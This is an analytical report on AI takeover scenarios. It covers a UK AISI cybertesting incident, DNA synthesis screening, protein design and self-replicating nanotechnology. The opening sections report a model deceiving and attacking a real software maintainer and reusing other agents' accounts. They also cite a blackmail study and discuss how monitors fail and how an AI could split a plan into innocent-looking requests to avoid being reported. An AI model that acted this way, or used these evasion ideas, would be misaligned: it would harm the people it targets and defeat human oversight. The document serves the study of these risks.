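AISI found that no harm resulted, but judged that in several cases it was only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance. The behaviour was very unevenly spread. The Mythos 5 row below uses the count in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), and the other rows are derived from AISI's totals.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions |
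|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21 percent) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3 percent) |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 |

The model did all this to finish the challenge. In a number of runs, a faulty instruction had made the challenge look impossible to solve within the rules, and AISI thinks near-impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules. But this doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because the model did the same in some runs where it had everything it needed. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone, but AISI had not forbidden deception either, assuming that a model with safety training would not need to be told.

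### Would it?

It matters a great deal whether Mythos 5 thought the maintainer was a real person. During the incident it called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this for AISI by replaying the incident with a simulated internet (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, 2026). They stopped the model just before it submitted the code, then added up to 16 pieces of information to its progress notes indicating that the maintainer was real and had no part in the test. They then either let it continue or asked it directly about the situation.

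After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds, but it still attacked in every observed run, even with all 16. It mostly stopped only when the notes also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, and even then it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models compared often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would cause real harm.

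So the model could answer correctly and still act badly, which makes asking an AI about its intentions an unreliable way to check them. Järviniemi and colleagues describe its thinking as motivated reasoning. It tended to believe on poor grounds that its targets were simulated, such as inferring that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file for AI coding tools. Depending on the model, explicit reasoning about harm appeared in only 11 to 57 percent of attacks.

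In the blackmail study, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55 percent of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, but in under 7 percent of those where it stated that it was in a test. In the maintainer incident, by contrast, believing that the people were simulated was associated with worse behaviour. Models probably respond to what they think a test is for. They may behave well if they suspect that their conduct is being tested, but treat everyone they meet as part of the exercise if they think they are in a hacking exercise.

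That makes improvement hard to measure. Constantin reports Anthropic's claim that its newer models began the same attack far less often in replays. Järviniemi and colleagues saw no attacks from one of them, Opus 5.5, but think this may be partly because it more often recognised that someone was testing its alignment. Such restraint might disappear when the model thinks nobody is checking.

As evidence about the takeover scenarios, the incident supports a modest version of instrumental convergence. A model with a dull, assigned goal turned to deception because honest routes seemed closed, much as Bostrom's thesis predicts. The incident did not show a model gathering money or computers for a lasting aim of its own. It came closest to the coordination Karnofsky assumes when one agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used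 the accounts it had left behind. But these agents all had the same task, so none had to give up its own goal to cooperate.

### What stands in the way

Identity checks sometimes fail. Mythos 5 got past the sign-up checks on GitHub, the site that hosts the project. Banks and landlords ask for more proof of identity than a website does, but the state-linked IT workers described earlier got past employers with false identities. However, real people used those identities, and an AI would have to find people to do that for it.

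Activity records helped in July, but only after a delay. The behaviour began on 25 July, but AISI's security team didn't notice unusual data leaving its systems until 28 July. The team then contained the problem within about an hour. A system that works much faster than people can do a lot in three days, and few organisations monitor their computers as closely as a government security institute does. AISI had no system in place to monitor the tests as they ran, so the alert came from general monitoring.

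Other AI systems could do some of this monitoring. Even crude automation helps. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple screening rules that flagged 52 of RentAHuman's 303 posts, with one false alarm. Catching a capable model is harder. Järviniemi and colleagues note that one of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed similar behaviour by Mythos 5, because the model's faulty reasoning would have made its actions look justified. A second AI is also no safeguard if it joins in, as the agents that reused each other's accounts did.

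People were the last safeguard in the maintainer incident. The maintainer rejected the code despite the invented supporters, and a member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only inside an isolated system built for the purpose. How well this protects a society depends on how many strange requests an AI has to make. As with secret recruitment, small chances of a report add up. If each request independently has a 2 percent chance of prompting a report that someone follows up, the chance of at least one such report is 64 percent after 50 requests and 98 percent after 200. Ordinary errands, such as a beer delivery, add little to this risk because people have no reason to report them. An AI is therefore much less likely to be caught this way if it can split its plan into innocent-looking jobs, or if it needs only one odd favour, like the AI in Yudkowsky's story. An AI that has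 to acquire and staff the headquarters Karnofsky describes would need to make nearly all of its requests look normal.

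## Ordering DNA: what the mail-order route requires

In Yudkowsky's 2008 story, the AI designs proteins, orders them by mail, and needs only one unwitting person to combine them. The chemistry is demanding, because the proteins must then assemble into a crude first machine. Yudkowsky retold the story in 2022 and called it a lower bound, meaning that a superintelligence could do at least this much and probably something cleverer.

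For the plan to work, the AI has to design its proteins correctly with little or no trial and error, and a company has to accept the order. The helper has to be competent enough to handle what arrives. The parts then have to work together on the first attempt, and a few small samples have to grow into something large enough to matter.

### From predicting proteins to designing machines

A protein is a chain of small molecules, called amino acids, that folds into a particular shape. DNA specifies the order of the amino acids. The folded shape largely determines what the protein does, but for decades nobody could reliably calculate it from the order. When Yudkowsky first told his story, critics asked how he knew that even a superintelligence could solve this problem without a computer the size of a planet.

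AlphaFold 2 undercut that objection in 2020 by predicting the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods could measure them, without a planet-sized computer. Yudkowsky has since pointed out that people raise the objection less often. AlphaFold 2's success is a good reason to distrust confident claims that no possible machine could do a given calculation.

AlphaFold's success is a weaker reason to think that the rest of the plan would work. AlphaFold was trained on a public archive of well over 100,000 protein structures that scientists had determined by experiment over about fifty years. Nobody has a comparable archive showing which newly invented molecular machines work, because people have built so few of them. Designing a protein is also a different problem from predicting the shape of a given one. The designer has to find a protein that does a particular job, which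 may require it to move, hold other molecules in exact positions, or pass through several shapes in the right order.

Protein design has nevertheless improved quickly. Enzymes are a good test because these proteins have to speed up a chemical reaction as well as hold a shape. Lauko and colleagues (2025), in *Computational design of serine hydrolases*, used AI to create enzymes that break a particular type of chemical bond in several steps. The enzymes' measured structures matched the designs to within about the width of an atom. The best one's catalytic efficiency, a standard measure of how well an enzyme works when its target is scarce, was about 220,000 per molar per second, which is respectable even compared with natural enzymes.

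*Complete computational design of high-efficiency Kemp elimination enzymes* (Listov et al., 2025) describes enzymes designed for a reaction that designers have long used as a benchmark. The best initial design differed from every known natural protein in more than 140 places and was about a hundred times as efficient as earlier computer designs. Earlier teams had usually started with a poor enzyme and improved it through many rounds of mutation and laboratory testing, but Listov's team did most of that work on a computer.

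In medicine, the company Chai Discovery reported in 2025 that its model Chai-2 had designed antibodies, proteins that stick to a chosen target, for 52 targets. The company made and tested at most 20 designs per target. About 16 percent of the designs stuck, and half of the targets had at least one that did. Older methods often screened thousands or millions of candidates to find one that stuck.

These results make the first assumption in Yudkowsky's story more plausible than it was in 2008. But an antibody that sticks to its target is a single part with a simple job. Protein designers have also made more machine-like objects. In *Computational design of mechanically coupled axle-rotor protein assemblies* (2022), Courbet and colleagues built protein rings that fit around protein axles. Microscope images showed the rings in several positions, as expected if they turned, but nothing drove them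 in one direction.

### Working the first time

Chai's two percentages are worth putting side by side. If every design had an independent 16 percent chance of success, 20 attempts would produce at least one success with probability

1 − 0.84^20 = 0.97

So nearly every target should have had a working antibody, but only half did. The failures were clustered, probably because some targets were hard for reasons that affected all the designs. If so, ordering more designs of the same kind would help less than the simple calculation suggests.

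The difference grows when a machine needs many parts. Suppose, for illustration, that it needs ten, each about as hard to design as one of these antibodies. If the chance of obtaining each part is 0.97, the chance of obtaining all ten is about 0.73. If it is 0.5, the chance of obtaining all ten is 0.001. In both cases, somebody has to test the candidates to find out which ones work. If an AI ordered a single untested design for each part, each would have a 0.16 chance of working, and the chance that all ten worked would be roughly one in a hundred million.

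A superintelligence would presumably design much better proteins than a 2025 model does. If 95 percent of its parts worked untested, a ten-part machine would work 60 percent of the time, but a fifty-part machine would work only 8 percent of the time. These figures cover only whether each part works alone, and parts that do can still fail to fit together.

Human designers deal with this by testing their designs and trying again. Some of the early enzymes Lauko's team made got stuck partway through the reaction, and the team used what it learned to choose better ones. An AI could do the same, but it would have to wait for results. Chai's cycle from design to laboratory result took just under two weeks. Ten cycles in a row would take several months, whereas Yudkowsky estimated about a week for the whole sequence.

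Yudkowsky would answer that a mind running a million times faster than ours has tens of thousands of years to think during each two-week wait, and so needs fewer cycles. That could well be true where scientists already understand the physics and lack only the patience or computing power to apply it, but it is much less convincing where nobody has made the relevant measurement. The main disagreement about this part of the story is probably how far thought can replace experiment, and the public evidence does not settle it. The enzyme results favour Yudkowsky to some extent, since better calculation replaced a great deal of laboratory work, though not yet all of it.

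### Who checks an order

Companies that make DNA check what a customer has ordered and who the customer is, a process called *synthesis screening*. They compare the order with sequences of concern, which are stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins, and confirm that the buyer has a legitimate use for the DNA. If something looks wrong, staff can ask questions, refuse the order or report it.

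The industry began screening orders largely on its own initiative. According to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*, a group of suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed on a common procedure for checking sequences and customers, keeping records, and deciding when to alert the authorities. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes the American system as a series of reactive steps by government and private companies.

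The United States has recently moved furthest towards enforcement. In April 2024 the White House required researchers who took federal money for the life sciences to buy synthetic DNA, and machines that make it, from suppliers that followed its screening rules. *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, from the part of the US health department that prepares for emergencies (ASPR), records that an executive order in May 2025 told agencies to revise or replace that framework. The replacement arrived on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, and takes full effect in October 2027.

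The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* reports that federally funded researchers will have to order DNA from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must use screening software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), check its customers' identities, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will also test suppliers, whereas the earlier framework let them vouch for themselves. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

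The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. They will have to block any job that a verified screener has not authorised. Otherwise, customers could use them to make DNA without involving a supplier or its staff.

But the obligation is a condition of federal funding, so the policy does not bind privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. It says only that agencies should encourage screening of all orders. A later president could also change it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, wants Congress to extend the checks to every supplier, and both chambers have bipartisan bills. One of them, the U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), would require the Secretary of Commerce to write binding regulations. Major American DNA companies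 have endorsed a law covering the whole market, and leaders in AI and the life sciences asked for one in an open letter that HEAL Security has reproduced.

British suppliers have guidance but no screening law. The UK government's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* is meant to reduce deliberate and accidental misuse without hindering legitimate research. In August 2026, ministers were considering stronger measures, according to The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026). One option was to amend existing law to require laboratories to verify that their customers are legitimate and report red flags to the authorities. The article cautions that a British law would have limited effect without coordination with the other countries where companies make DNA.

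In the European Union, screening is part of the proposed European Biotech Act, which is mainly meant to make the European biotechnology industry more competitive (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). Screening belongs in the bill partly for commercial reasons. According to the proposal's text, published by the Council of the European Union, national rules are "divergent or absent", which raises costs and weakens prevention. Careful suppliers currently have to compete with any that spend less on checks.

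The EU's biotech bill was not yet law in June 2026, when the European Parliament was still preparing its first position, according to BILL's legislative tracker entry *European Biotech Act*. National governments had agreed a position on a companion directive, but that directive concerns genetically modified micro-organisms and the processing of organs, according to ESWI's *EU Ministers agree negotiating position on Biotech Act I directive*. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* compares three options for Europe: voluntary guidance, a condition attached to EU research funding and procurement, and a mandatory rule. As of late 2026, Britain has voluntary guidance and the United States has something like the funding condition. Neither country nor the EU has a mandatory rule in force for every supplier.

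Rules in one country can still affect suppliers elsewhere. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that the United States could spread screening without a treaty by making it a condition of access to the American market, since foreign companies want American customers. This is plausible for large exporters, but it would take time, and the American policy is not yet fully in force.

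### What screening means for the story

Governments wrote these rules mostly with human misuse in mind. The customer check is the part of screening that applies most directly to Yudkowsky's hypothetical machine. As with leases and bank accounts, a person or an organisation would have to appear as the buyer and explain what the order was for. The unwitting helper in the story would therefore have to pass as a legitimate customer as well as do the physical work, and the supplier would keep their name on record.

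Records deter people because people fear being caught later. According to the open letter, awareness of traceability "itself deters misuse." This deterrence works less well against an AI that expects to be beyond anyone's reach by the time investigators arrive. An eight-year archive would be of little use if the whole sequence took a week, but a year of orders, failures and new orders would give investigators time to notice a pattern. The value of screening in this scenario depends a good deal on how often the AI has to experiment.

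Screening was never meant to be the only safeguard. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats it as one part of prevention, alongside laboratory regulation and controls on AI models, and covers detection, attribution and response in separate chapters. Screening is best thought of as a way to make a plan slower and more visible, which does the most damage to plans that depend on speed and secrecy.

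### Competent hands

The helper's job of mixing liquids is harder than the story makes it sound. Biological products can spoil, stick to their containers or fail because somebody measured badly, and a beginner may not notice. Scientists call the practical skill that written instructions leave out *tacit knowledge*. Experiments can partly answer whether AI can supply it, and researchers have started to run them.

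The research group Active Site ran the largest such trial in the summer of 2025 and published it as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). It randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. Participants spent up to eight weeks attempting standard tasks in a real laboratory, such as measuring small volumes of liquid and keeping cells alive.

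| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 77 | 76 |
| Completed the core series of tasks | 4 (5.2 percent) | 5 (6.6 percent) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 53 (68.8 percent) | 42 (55.3 percent) |

AI made no detectable difference to the main result. It may have helped a little with individual tasks, since the AI group did better on four of the five. Across all five tasks, AI made success an estimated 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. The trial therefore rules out a transformative effect, at least with the models of that time, but is consistent with anything from a slight hindrance to a substantial benefit.

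Novices gain far more from AI when they work at a computer than when they do hands-on lab work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on difficult biology problems that they solved at a computer. Those with access to AI models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and on several sets of problems they beat experts who had no AI. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, who did not always know what to ask or which answers to trust.

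The contrast fits the idea of tacit knowledge, but the laboratory result is limited evidence. Very few people in either group finished the core tasks, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The models it tested are also well over a year old now, which is a long time in this field. A newer model that watched through a camera and corrected mistakes as they happened might do much better. An AI with money could also hire someone with training instead of a beginner, but a trained person is more likely to wonder what the work is for.

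### Laboratories with fewer hands

Robots in automated laboratories could do the lab work instead of a beginner. They move liquids and samples between instruments, and customers can send instructions over the internet. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks described an experiment in which GPT-5 proposed recipes for making a harmless, widely used test protein more cheaply. Robots in an automated laboratory tried the recipes, and the model used the results to propose the next round.

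After six rounds and more than 36,000 different mixtures, the cost of making the protein had fallen by 40 percent compared with the best earlier method. An AI chose what to try, at a scale that few human teams would attempt by hand. The mail-order story leaves out this repeated design and testing.

The task suited automation unusually well because every mixture was a variation on the same recipe and an instrument could measure the outcome as a number. People still had to prepare materials and oversee the equipment, and the result concerned one protein in one system. Inventing a new type of machine would involve experiments that fail for unfamiliar reasons, and the robots might lack the right instrument to find out why.

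An AI that used an automated laboratory would not have to find a skilled person to do the work, but it would have to gain the trust of the company that runs the laboratory. A stranger mixing the ingredients may not care what they are, but a company has staff, contracts and a record of each experiment, and it has to protect a business worth much more than one customer's fee. The AI could avoid both problems only by controlling its own laboratory, and acquiring the property and equipment for one would be slower.

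### From a few vials to something large

Fodor, the critic of long scenarios discussed earlier, argues that an AI could not get enough protein quickly enough. A courier can deliver only a small quantity in a few days, and an AI that wanted to compete with governments would need a great deal of material. To make the protein itself, the AI would need laboratories, which take time to build and equip, and probably lawyers to obtain the permits. Fodor argues that it could not do all this in days.

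The reply is that the quantity in the post doesn't matter if the first machine can copy itself. One milligram is too little to do much with, but it grows very quickly if it keeps doubling. To get from a milligram to a thousand tonnes, the mass has to increase by a factor of a trillion, which takes about 40 doublings:

2^40 ≈ 1,100,000,000,000

One defender of the scenario suggested that an ideal machine might double in about 100 seconds. Forty doublings would then take a little over an hour. They would take 40 days at one doubling a day, and about nine months at one a week. Even nine months would be fast compared with building an ordinary industry.

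The arithmetic is right, and it answers Fodor if we assume the machine can be built. But doubling continues only while every copy can find energy and each of the materials it needs, and the scarcest of these sets the limit. In a sealed vial, they would run out almost immediately. Outdoors, the machine would also have to compete with bacteria and other organisms that have been competing for the same materials for billions of years. Another participant in the same discussion doubted that a protein-based machine would survive long before something ate it or damaged it by accident. The defender replied that engineers often beat nature because they can use better materials and, unlike evolution, don't need every intermediate design to work.

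Early growth is also small compared with the final total. After 20 of the 40 doublings, the milligram has become only about a kilogram. If each doubling took a week, people who knew to look for the material would have about four and a half months before it reached that amount. If each took 100 seconds, they would have about half an hour.

If the machine can't copy itself, Fodor's objection is close to decisive. A few milligrams of protein that can't multiply would have little practical use, and the AI would still face all the ordinary problems of manufacturing. The mail-order route therefore depends mainly on whether a self-copying machine can exist, how fast it could copy itself, and what it would need from its surroundings.

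## Self-replicating molecular machines: what physics allows and what has been built

A *self-replicator* is anything that builds copies of itself from its surroundings. The solar-powered algae that Yudkowsky and Soares point to are one example. They typically double in ten to twenty hours, and one recently developed strain takes little more than two. The dispute is over whether an AI could build artificial self-replicators that outdo living cells, and how long it would need.

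### The argument from biology

Cells are full of moving parts. A protein called kinesin carries cargo along fibres in nerve cells, walking at up to 200 steps a second, and the enzyme that makes cells' chemical fuel has a rotor that turns much like a water wheel. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares give the most attention to the ribosome, which reads genetic instructions and links amino acids in the order they specify. They compare it to a universal 3D printer for the building blocks of life. The comparison is a little generous, because ribosomes only join amino acids, but they can produce an enormous range of proteins, and some of those proteins make other materials, such as bone and wood.

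They then argue that engineers can go further than nature has. Aircraft carry loads ten thousand times heavier than the strongest birds can, at more than ten times the speed of the fastest. Evolution's need for every intermediate design to work, mentioned earlier, puts many good designs out of its reach. Suppose an improvement needs five genes at once, and one animal in ten carries each of them. If the genes occur independently, the share of animals with all five is

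0.1^5 = 0.00001

or one in 100,000. An advantage that appears so rarely has almost no chance of spreading, however large it is. An engineer can make all five changes together.

This is a good reason to think that better designs than nature's exist, but a weaker reason to expect better self-replicators. Aircraft fly faster and lift more than birds, but birds can reproduce on a diet of seeds and insects, and no aircraft has ever built another aircraft. Natural selection has favoured efficient copying for more than three billion years, and engineers have built nothing that copies itself nearly as well as a cell does.

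### What holds a protein together

Another reason Yudkowsky expects something better than cells is that he considers proteins weak. For more than fifteen years he has said that van der Waals forces, which he likens to static cling, hold proteins together, while covalent bonds hold diamond together. Breaking a covalent bond, in which atoms share electrons, typically takes hundreds of kilojoules per mole, compared with a few at most for van der Waals forces.

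In 2023 a computational physicist who writes as titotal called this claim false. Every link in a protein's chain of amino acids is covalent. Hydrogen bonds, with energies of around 10 kilojoules per mole, hold neighbouring stretches of the folded chain together. In a diagram of one common type of fold, titotal counted the bonds and found that roughly nine in ten were covalent. Some proteins, such as the keratin in horn, also have covalent links between the folds.

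Yudkowsky replied that a material fails at its weakest joints, just as a structure of steel beams joined with Scotch tape is only as strong as the tape. He withdrew one version of the claim, that biology "sticks to" ionic bonds and static cling, because lignin, which stiffens wood, is a counterexample. He also admitted that his explanation does not work for bone. He said bone's individual bonds are as strong as diamond's, and that bone is weaker mainly because its structure is irregular and full of fault lines.

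Yudkowsky is closer to the truth about what holds a protein in its folded shape, and titotal is closer about what holds its chain together. A Macmillan textbook states that weak interactions largely determine a protein's structure, but van der Waals forces are only one of several kinds it lists. Many weak bonds can together withstand more force than one strong bond, so counting bonds doesn't settle how strong a material is. An organic chemist who checked titotal's argument pointed out that if you try to pull a long strand out of Kevlar or collagen, the strand snaps before the weak bonds along its length give way.

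Weak bonds are also useful. They help an enzyme grip a molecule, change shape and let go, and they help a cell take a damaged protein apart and reuse the pieces. A machine with only strong bonds would be tougher than a cell but would have more trouble releasing molecules and repairing itself.

### Drexler's proposal and Smalley's objection

In *Nanosystems* (1992), the engineer Eric Drexler described machines of this stronger kind and proposed building them by *mechanosynthesis*, which means placing atoms or molecules one at a time with a mechanical tool. Chemists normally let molecules collide at random under conditions that favour the reaction they want. Yudkowsky and Soares compare ordinary chemistry to shaking a bag of Lego bricks, and mechanosynthesis to putting each brick where you want it. One design of the kind Drexler explored is a planetary gear of about 3,500 atoms, roughly a third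 as many as in haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in blood. Yudkowsky and Soares say the book's deliberately cautious calculations allow for tiny factories that run on sunlight, take their materials from the air and double in number every hour.

Drexler favoured diamond and similar materials because they are stiff. Heat makes every small object jitter, and the typical movement at the tip of a mechanical arm is

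jitter = √(kT / s)

where T is the temperature, k is a constant of nature (Boltzmann's constant) and s is the arm's stiffness. At room temperature, an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre jitters by about 0.02 nanometres, an eighth of the distance between neighbouring carbon atoms in diamond. An arm a hundred times floppier jitters by 0.2 nanometres, which is more than the whole distance, so it could not reliably pick out one atom from its neighbours.

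Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, argued against Drexler in a published exchange in 2003. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis* (2026), an article in a cryonics newsletter sympathetic to Drexler, summarises Smalley's two best-known objections. The "fat fingers" objection was that steering a reaction means controlling many atoms at once, and there isn't room for that many tools. The "sticky fingers" objection was that a tool that can grip a reactive atom may be unable to let it go. Smalley thought real control would take something very like an enzyme. Drexler answered that he had never proposed a separate finger for each atom. His tools would hold a reactive group by an ordinary chemical bond and bring it to the right place and angle, and the geometry would favour one reaction over the others.

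Yudkowsky's phrase for the result, "diamondoid bacteria", has caused some confusion. To most chemists, diamondoids are a family of cage-shaped molecules of carbon and hydrogen, the simplest being adamantane. Supporters of Drexler's programme use the word more loosely for almost any very stiff solid. The machines would not be bacteria in the biological sense. Yudkowsky later switched to "covalently bonded" bacteria, and titotal objected that real bacteria are full of covalent bonds.

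### The first attempt, on diamond

Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, who had extended Drexler's work, started the Nanofactory Collaboration in the early 2000s. The project planned to have large-scale parallel assembly working by 2023 and commercial nanofactories by 2030. When titotal reviewed the project in 2023, every publication it had listed appeared to be theory or computer simulation.

A typical paper simulated a tool placing two carbon atoms on a diamond surface. titotal compares the task to laying bricks by gluing your hand to a brick, gluing the brick to the wall and then tearing your hand away. In the simulation, attaching the carbon to the surface released about 3 electronvolts, and pulling the tool away took about 5. Pulling the carbon off with the tool took less energy than leaving it on the diamond. The better of two tool designs left the carbon behind in only one of five simulated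 attempts. In a later, more elaborate simulation, the same design succeeded every time, which titotal found hard to believe.

The project had one experimental team, led by Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham who had publicly criticised Drexler's ideas. Moriarty's group spent ten months on diamond and got only a few poor images of the surface. Diamond is so hard that it damages the microscope's tip, which the researchers had to restore on a piece of metal each time before continuing. They switched to silicon and made a tiny mechanical switch, but they did not deposit carbon.

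Moriarty told titotal that the world was a very long way from Yudkowsky's scenario, and that nobody had yet used such a probe to assemble even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure. titotal guessed that nanofactories were at least 60 years off at the existing rate of research, if they were possible at all. Enthusiasts had been far too optimistic before; in 1999, Yudkowsky expected molecular nanotechnology by 2010.

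### Carbon on silicon, 2025 and 2026

Progress resumed at CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa that has Canadian government funding and has published papers co-authored by Freitas and Merkle. Its researchers use a scanning tunnelling microscope, which brings a probe so close to a surface that a small electric current crosses the gap and reveals the position of individual atoms. The probe is normally a sharp metal needle, and the exact shape of its tip is unknown. The company replaced the needle with a flat silicon chip and stood specially designed molecules upright on the surface opposite. Each molecule serves as both the probe and a tool that can react with the chip. The molecules have a core of adamantane, with one germanium atom substituted in most of the experiments, so the tools are diamondoid even though the silicon they work on is not.

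Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, describe how they add carbon to a silicon chip. They first use voltage pulses to remove two hydrogen atoms from the target site. They then raise the voltage further to remove a protective iodine atom from a tool, which exposes a reactive pair of carbon atoms. With the voltage off, they bring the chip towards the tool, moving 50 trillionths of a metre closer on each attempt and taking a new image each time. A change in the image shows that the carbon has moved to the chip, and the next addition needs a fresh tool.

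| Operation on silicon | Successes |
|---|---|
| Remove a chosen hydrogen atom | 27 of 28 |
| Place a pair of carbon atoms | 184 of 197 |
| Place a second pair beside the first | 71 of 73 |
| Extend one pair into a four-atom chain | 45 of 49 |
| Extend the other pair as well | 27 of 32 |
| Remove a silicon atom with a redesigned tool | 163 of 163 |

The hydrogen figure comes from an earlier experiment that Biostasis describes. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026) is the source of the silicon figure. Cowie's team also placed nine pairs of carbon atoms in the shape of an X.

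These results largely answer the sticky-fingers objection, at least for a few reactions, because they show that a tool can hold carbon, put it in a chosen place and let go. Titotal's review found that nobody had managed to place a few carbon atoms on diamond. That finding is now partly out of date, although the new work is on silicon and its longest carbon chain has four atoms. Moriarty's own field has also advanced. *From London to Morse via Binnig, Quate, and Gerber* (Alonso Perez, Blunt and colleagues, 2026), a review of the Nottingham group's work, includes the assembly of metal clusters by transferring single atoms from the tip.

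A self-replicator would need far more operations. Multiplying the success rates for the four carbon steps gives about a 70 percent chance of finishing an eight-atom pattern without a mistake. A gear with 3,500 atoms would take 1,750 steps at two atoms a step. Without error correction, a 50 percent chance of building the gear without a mistake would require an error rate of no more than about one in 2,500 steps. Correction is possible in principle because the researchers can inspect each step, and Blue's team has already removed a stray silicon atom left by an earlier step.

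Speed is the larger problem. A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10^22 atoms. Placing two atoms per second would take about 800 trillion years, and real operations are much slower. An AI at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States spent more than 25 hours moving molecules one by one to make a single structure, as Adrien (2026) reports in *Cette IA construit un matériau, molécule par molécule*. Automation spares people the tedium, but only enormous numbers of tools working in parallel could produce a useful quantity. Drexler's plan is for the machines to build more machines, but nobody has built a machine that can do this.

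### Outside the vacuum chamber

All the Ottawa results were obtained in an extreme vacuum at 4 or 77 degrees above absolute zero. The replicators that kill people or consume the biosphere in some scenarios would have to work outdoors, where it is warm, wet and dirty. In 2023 the blogger bhauth argued that a machine able to do this would end up as ordinary biology with some useless extra parts.

A self-replicating machine the size of a cell could not melt its building material at a nozzle as a 3D printer does, because heat spreads too quickly at that scale to keep one spot hot and its surroundings cool. It would have to add material through chemical reactions at a surface instead. That rules out many metals. Each fresh layer of aluminium, for example, would react with air or water to form oxide or hydroxide. Scarce elements would also limit growth, as a shortage of iron often does for algae.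 Diamond needs only carbon, but the forms of carbon reactive enough to build it would attack the rest of the machinery. bhauth also knew of no way to take finished diamond apart at low temperatures, so a machine inside a diamond shell might be unable to open it to divide.

If the inside of the machine were dry, electrical and other attractions would make the small parts stick together. A vacuum would leak whenever the machine took in materials, and pumping it out again would use too much energy. Filling the machine with water solves these problems, but then the water molecules constantly knock everything about. bhauth thinks the reactions would need flexible, enzyme-like tools, and a rigid arm would help little if the tool at its end flaps around. Cells have motors that carry things to a particular place, but they use them mostly for large cargo, because every step uses energy and small molecules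 drift to where they are needed without it.

The Ottawa experiments count against one part of this argument, since a rigid tool nothing like an enzyme controlled the reactions well, but the tools worked in a vacuum, which is consistent with another part. Some of bhauth's readers complained that he ruled out each change to biology separately, when a good design might change several things together. For instance, power could arrive as electricity or mechanical motion, so that no fuel molecules had to enter the vacuum. One reader added that a machine that copied itself more slowly than bacteria could still be worth having if it made things cells can't, such as better computers.

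bhauth's objections are much stronger against a free-living replicator than against a nanofactory inside a sealed building. A factory could have pumps, refrigeration, purified ingredients and a power supply, all of which ordinary industry would have to provide. It might make its owner very rich or powerful, but it could not spread across a continent by itself.

### How much experiment can thought replace?

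Yudkowsky and Soares's "best guess" is that an early superintelligence could master this technology, because they see the task as mostly a matter of thinking and do not expect the testing to take very long. They say the guess isn't critical to their book, and they deliberately gave the AI in its takeover story no general ability to build things atom by atom.

A simple formula shows how much depends on the testing:

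total time = thinking time ÷ a + experiment time ÷ b

Here *a* is how many times faster the AI thinks than people do, and *b* is how many times faster it completes the experiments, whether by needing fewer trials, running more of them at once or using faster equipment. Suppose, for illustration, that half of titotal's 60 years is thinking and half is experiment. An AI that thinks a million times faster than people would finish the 30 years of thinking in about 16 minutes, but if *b* is 1, the project would still take 30 years. Finishing the experiments in a year would require a *b* of 30, and finishing in a week would require about 1,600.

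Simulation is the obvious way to raise *b*. The equations that govern atoms and electrons are well known, but nobody can solve them exactly for more than a few particles, so chemists rely on approximations. With the usual method, a system with ten times as many atoms takes roughly a thousand times as much computing. According to titotal, good calculations can occupy a supercomputer for days or weeks, and even a fast-thinking AI would have to wait for them. Machine learning greatly reduces the computing that some simulations need, but it requires reliable training data.

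In the Ottawa work, researchers could calculate bond strengths but needed experiments to find out how often the tool would leave its carbon on the chip. Blue's team calculated the strengths of the two bonds that hold the carbon as the tool pulls away, and got 5.21 and 5.18 electronvolts, which were too close to predict which bond would break. In experiments on bare silicon, the tool left its carbon behind in 107 of 197 attempts and often pulled out a silicon atom instead. Cowie's team also calculated nearly equal strengths for the two bonds on hydrogen-coated silicon, but there the carbon stayed on the chip more than nine times out of ten.

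But Blue's team did use theory to design a tool that only removed silicon. They shortened the tool's legs and replaced its germanium atom with carbon, which raised the strength of its bond to 5.49 electronvolts. The new tool removed silicon in all 163 attempts and never left carbon behind. Calculation worked when the margin was about 0.3 electronvolts and failed when it was about 0.03. A clever designer could therefore save a lot of testing by avoiding designs that depend on small margins, provided enough other designs exist.

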